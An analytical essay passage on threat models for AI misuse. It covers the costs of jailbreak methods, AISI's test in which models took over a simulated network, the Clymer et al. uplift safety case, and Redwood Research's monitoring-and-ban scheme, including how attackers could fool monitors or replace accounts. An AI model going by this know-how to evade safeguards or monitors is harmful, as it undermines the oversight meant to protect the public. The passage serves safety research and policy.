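| Repeated attempts within one session (Pfister and colleagues) | No, the user isn't the attacker | Partly, the work ran across many sessions |
| Instructions planted in material that the model reads | Yes | No |
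| An account holder who misuses a model with tools over days or weeks | No | Yes |

Unlike EchoLeak, the campaign is evidence that attackers attempt this kind of attack and that it does harm. It is much weaker evidence about how other attackers behave. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, though it suggests that the case probably reflects what happens with other leading models. Anthropic noticed the group because its activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak and several per second, so a more patient group might have escaped notice.

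Some real attacks can't help us choose a threat model because their methods aren't known. In November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. But the government hasn't identified the tools or methods, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Without those details, we can't tell what the attackers had to control or which defence would have stopped them.

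### When simple methods stop paying

The phishers and the spies both relied on familiar methods, and it is tempting to conclude that future attackers will too. That depends on why they chose those methods. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Each success then costs, on average,

*c* / *p*,

and an attacker who cares only about cost picks the method with the lowest value.

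Suppose a role-play prompt costs $1 of the attacker's time and works one time in five, while a computer search for a gibberish suffix costs $40 and works four times in five. A success costs $5 on average with role-play and $50 with a suffix, so attackers use role-play and the company's logs fill up with it. The company then trains its model until role-play works only one time in 100, which raises the average cost of a success to $100. The gibberish suffix is now the cheaper method, but the logs from before the change contain no examples of it.

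A fall in *c* can have the same effect even if the defence doesn't change. If searching cost $2 instead of $40, a success with gibberish would cost $2.50, half the original price of role-play. Capable AI could lower *c* by doing work that used to require an expert.

### An expert's work for $168

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built as its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had strong security controls, and AISI hadn't planted a way in for the models to find.

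Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier tests of this kind.

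GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. If its true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, a run of 12 successes would have had less than a 5% chance. So the result is unlikely to be luck, but the conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
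- One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, also found a sharp rise in ability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

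Even with these reservations, a cost this low makes more attacks worth trying. An attack that costs *c* and would bring in *G* is worth attempting if its chance of success is above *c*/*G*. For a $50,000 gain, an attacker who pays a specialist $10,000 per attempt needs a 20% chance of success, while one who pays $168 needs about 0.34%. The $168 covers only the model's computing, so a real attacker would also have to pay for getting into the network, bypassing the model's safeguards and avoiding detection. But the total could be several times higher and still be far below the specialist's fee.

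Attackers can avoid the safeguards by using models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 these were about seven months behind the leading models on an easier AISI network test, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A test that cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro, though a cheaper run doesn't necessarily succeed. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI expects that downloadable models may match the Zero Energy result in 2027.

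### Which evidence goes out of date

AI makes both expertise and simple attacks cheaper, so attacks need not become more sophisticated. If a model can write a thousand variations on a role-play prompt for a few cents, role-play may remain an attacker's best choice. The reports from 2026 fit this pattern so far. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but the weaknesses that attackers exploited weren't new. IBTimes UK reports that, in the NCSC's view, the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

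Evidence about what attackers want probably stays valid longer than evidence about how they get it. The NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make the groups faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Phishers, for example, wanted passwords in 2022 and most likely still do in 2026. A company can therefore trust old case reports more when deciding what to protect than when deciding which inputs to leave out of its threat model.

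Evidence about attackers' methods can go out of date quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). After GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That advice is about networks, and chatbot jailbreaks may change more slowly or more quickly. But much of the public evidence about jailbreakers dates from 2025 or earlier, including WildChat's first million conversations and the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023.

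Experiments go out of date for the same reason. Older LLMs wrote the fluent attacks that did so badly in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, and models have improved a great deal since. If a current model can write fluent attacks that work as well as gibberish, attackers have no reason to send anything that a perplexity filter would flag. Rerunning the comparison with attacks written by a current model would test this without any data on real attackers.

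## How safety cases and rules justify a threat model

A company about to release a powerful model has to decide, on the evidence it has, whether the model is safe enough, and then defend that decision to managers, regulators or outside reviewers. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, describes two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. If the model is that capable, the company needs a control case, which is an argument that its safeguards keep the risk low. A control case has to include much more detail about attackers, because most safeguards slow attackers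 down without stopping all of them.

### A novice with less than $30,000

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a hypothetical company's case that its assistant adds less than a certain amount of expected harm per year.

The attacker is a novice who acts alone, has little or no relevant experience and has less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. These conditions exclude states, skilled groups and anyone who could do the harm in a few days. Like the perplexity constraint, they limit which attacks the company has to consider, but no filter can enforce them, so a skilled group could still open an account. Clymer and colleagues therefore have to claim separately that the assistant could push the risk over the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. They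 support this claim with experts' assessment of tests of what the model can do.

The company trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and, every 24 hours, retrains its models on the jailbreaks it learns about.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route, and a red team tries to get them answered. The company grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with what the model would say without safeguards, and records how long each tester took. When a tester would have lost an account, the company tells them and adds time to their score, because actually banning them would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and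 experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

Red-teamers don't have to resemble novice attackers, as long as they are at least as good at getting past the safeguards. The company hires skilled contractors, pays them for succeeding and makes sure they own no shares in it. They may buy jailbreaks on the black market and start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in a useful order. Such differences are acceptable if they make success easier for the red-teamers than for a real attacker. But the company still has to extrapolate from the time its red-teamers spent to what a novice could do by trying for as long as a year.

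Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to convert the testers' hours into an estimate of risk. Red-teaming supplies only one of the model's seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | How long novices keep trying | Experts' judgement |
| *D* | Damage per successful attempt | Experts' judgement |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts' judgement |
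| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests | Red team |

The expected damage per year in any situation is

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

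and the assistant's contribution is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. To find the chance of success with safeguards, *p*ₚₒₛₜ, they assume that novices make the same requests as before but need longer:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and each success would kill 1,000 people. Without safeguards, a novice makes three requests per working day. With safeguards, each request takes an extra working day, because finding a jailbreak takes two hours and bans add six. Three requests then take four days instead of one, so a novice who works for 120 days gets as far as one who works for 30 days without safeguards.

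| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 120 days | 15% | 0.2% | 6% | 1% |
| 360 days | 5% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 2.7% | 0.40% |

The protected assistant adds

10 × 1,000 × (0.0040 − 0.0013) = 27

expected deaths per year. If the company has set its limit at 50, it can release the assistant. The result changes a great deal with the inputs.

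| Change to the example | Expected deaths added per year |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 27 |
| 2 attempts a year | 5 |
| 100 attempts a year | 270 |
| 20% of novices persist for 360 days, and 65% give up after 30 | 72 |
| The assistant's release doubles the number of attempts to 20 | 67 |
| The safeguards fail completely | 257 |

The number of attempts is probably the least certain input, since most people who consider making one never tell anyone. If experts can't say whether it is nearer 2 or 100, the estimate could vary by a factor of 50, while removing every safeguard would change it by a factor of about ten. In this example, the company's claim to be under its limit amounts to claiming that at most 18 novices a year make a serious attempt.

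The model is much more reliable for comparing safeguards. The safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk whether two people try or a hundred, because *a* and *D* cancel out, and they still remove 86% with the more persistent novices. A company can therefore use the model to choose between two sets of safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

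The doubled attempts in the table show a gap in the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If an assistant makes people more confident of success, more of them may try. The researchers say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by entering a higher number of attempts. They also warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies for no reason.

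Expert judgement also supports much of the written safety case. Experts decide whether the requests represent what novices would ask, whether more than three answers a day would help a novice, and whether the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

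### When a jailbreak spreads

Red-teaming continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use what they learn. A company that kept a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk crossed the limit.

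This argument depends on attackers being slow. If the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The argument also assumes that the company notices the jailbreak. Offering a bounty and monitoring public forums would help with jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but less with one that a small group keeps to itself.

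### Catching attackers instead of stopping every request

Redwood Research, Clymer's employer, has also published a more optimistic argument about bans. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remain about as easy to jailbreak as Claude 2 and GPT-4, which were current at the time.

For biological weapons, the company would remove the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate model to people who need it. Users would have to show identification such as a passport. Several AI monitors would check requests and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone caught seeking help with a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and report the would-be bioterrorists to the FBI.

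The monitors can miss most harmful requests, because the company has to catch an attacker only once. If they catch each request with probability *d*, the chance of catching someone who makes *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

With *d* = 5% and *n* = 100, this is 99.4%. In Redwood Research's example, the experts read only 0.1% of all requests. A false alarm takes them some time to read but doesn't block the user.

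The calculation relies on several claims about attackers, and its result is much worse if any of them is wrong.

| Claim about attackers | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| They need at least 100 requests | Someone who needs only ten gets caught 40% of the time |
| They can't reliably fool the monitors | If one attacker in 20 gets caught on every request and the other 19 never do, the average is still 5% per request, but 95% of attackers succeed |
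| A ban ends the attempt | If they can replace accounts, 100 requests cost them about five accounts |
| Few people try | With 200 attackers, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets through |

Redwood Research responds to the last problem by proposing that the company should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people who tried to build biological weapons with the model. At a 99.4% detection rate, the company would catch all of the first four attackers about 98% of the time, so it would probably get the warning early. But the warning comes from the same monitors. If attackers have learned to fool them, there will be few investigations, and the company may conclude that nobody is trying to build weapons with the model.

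The number of requests is easier to study. Redwood Research assumes that a small team of people who aren't top experts would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, probably hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. It admits that a few very good answers might be enough, and that its argument could depend on this point. In experiments where novices use a model for a difficult biology task, researchers could count the requests made by those who succeeded. They would have to repeat the count for each new generation of models, since a more capable model may solve the same problem in fewer exchanges.

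A red team can test the detection rate. Redwood Research wants biology and LLM experts to try about 50 varied requests and to have a very high probability of getting caught. If the monitors had a 5% chance of detecting each request, the experts would have only a 92% chance of being caught at least once. Raising that to 99% would require a detection chance of about 9% per request.

The safety argument about cybercrime assumes different attackers. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Redwood Research expects AI to do harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. It suggests that limiting criminals to 100,000 successful requests might be enough to keep damage below $100 million, an average of $1,000 per request. That limit needs rechecking now that a model can take over a simulated company network for $168, because a single task might cause far more than $1,000 in damage.

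In the uplift model, the most dangerous novice is one who keeps trying for a year, whereas in Redwood Research's calculation each extra request makes an arrest more likely. In both, the most worrying attacker is someone who can replace accounts and keep trying. Both arguments therefore depend on effective identity checks, and neither applies to models that people can download and run themselves.

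### What official guidance asks for

Companies don't have to write a safety case of this kind, and the official texts differ in how much they ask for about attackers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, is voluntary guidance. It classifies attackers by what they want, know and can do, which helps a company describe its assumptions. It deliberately doesn't cover how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks and defences, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. It says that testing before release can make an attack take more effort or ability than would-be attackers have. A company would need evidence about attackers to know how hard an attack must be, but the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to collect it.

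The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also makes recommendations, but more demanding ones. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. The institute says it is valuable to name the attackers and any assumptions in the first step. It asks for evidence about the safeguards, such as red-team results and automated tests, ideally gathered or reviewed by outsiders. A developer could therefore follow the principles by stating that its attackers are novices and showing that the safeguards stop novices, without showing that the real attackers are novices.

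The EU comes closest to requiring evidence about attackers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is optional, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

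A company that signs the code agrees to develop scenarios in which its model causes large-scale harm and to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It must also gather and consider information from sources other than tests of the model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and literature reviews. The code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. After release, the company must monitor how people use the model, for instance by checking public forums and known malware.

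This gives a regulator good grounds to ask where an assumption about attackers came from. But the company chooses which methods suit the risk, and an estimate can be as simple as "unlikely". Interviews with a few experts might be enough. The code also requires testers to be as skilled at getting the most out of a model as the attackers in the company's scenarios, which is a demanding standard only if the scenarios include skilled attackers.

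The code is more specific about who might steal a model. Companies must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside groups not backed by a state. The code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no existing access to the company. The definition gives companies a specific threat to defend against and a way to compare their defences, but it isn't evidence that such groups exist or are trying to steal models.

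The drafters also avoided the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They call the work "risk modelling", define it as specifying how a risk could become real, and require companies to use methods that are at least state of the art. Jan and Charbel argue in *A call for better risk modelling* that the state of the art has severe flaws. If they are right, a company can meet the requirement with a poor model of attackers because nobody has a better one.

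### What companies put in their own frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, so a company can't do well just by listing safeguards.

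The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that attackers' capabilities influence which safeguards developers choose, as do technical limits, available resources and how much risk developers will accept. Developers then check whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to get round them. As in the UK principles, these checks can show that a safeguard stops the assumed attacker, but not that the assumption was right.

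The EU code lets companies set their main thresholds without considering attackers. Its risk tiers must refer to what a model can do, and companies may add estimates of risk. A tier might be "can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen", which a company can test without knowing whether any novice wants to make one. This makes the decision to add safeguards easier to check, but it postpones the question of attackers until the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues begin their safety case by converting a company's qualitative risk levels into numbers, which requires a figure for *a*.

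### Estimates with almost no data behind them

The strongest objection to this is that nobody has enough data on catastrophic misuse to estimate how often people attempt it. There have been very few attempts to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, and those who planned one before LLMs existed may have little in common with those who would use one now. Experts who agree on a figure may also be relying on the same few cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, so surveying more experts may add little evidence.

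A lack of known attempts doesn't narrow the estimate much either. Suppose no serious attempts are known from the past ten years. If every serious attempt became known, the true rate would be below 0.3 a year with 95% confidence. If only one in 20 became known, the rate could be as high as six a year.

Waiting to see how many attacks succeed would not test the estimate well either. The invented example predicts 0.027 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 37 years. If the true rate were ten times as high, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in five years. A company could therefore be badly wrong about its risk for years without any sign of it, which is close to Herley's problem with unfalsifiable claims. A precise figure such as 27 deaths a year may persuade a regulator more than the evidence justifies.

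Defenders of safety cases reply that a company has to make some assumption about attackers anyway, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it. A critic who thinks the company has underestimated attackers can replace ten attempts with 50 and see that the added risk rises to 135 expected deaths, well over the limit. They couldn't do this calculation if the company had only labelled the risk "low" without explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that developers may need to keep revisiting their assumptions as threats and models change.

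Companies can also observe failed attempts, which should be much more common than successful ones. If a company expects ten attempts a year and refers 30 credible suspects to the police in six months, its estimate is too low. If it refers nobody, the estimate may be right or its monitors may be missing people. The misuse reports that AI companies publish have the same problem.

The reply gives a convincing reason to write assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make the resulting estimate accurate, and it helps only if critics can see the assumptions. Under the EU code, the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, while any public summary may omit commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards. Some secrecy is sensible, since knowing the detection rate would help an attacker, but a company could publish its estimate of the number of attempts without helping attackers.

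The code does require companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and to update their report if one of them occurs. For example, a company could set a threshold for the number of police referrals, the black-market price of jailbreaks, or the number of requests that novices need in experiments. This resembles Herley's remedy of saying in advance what would count against a security claim. It would be useful even if the original estimate of attempts were little better than a guess.
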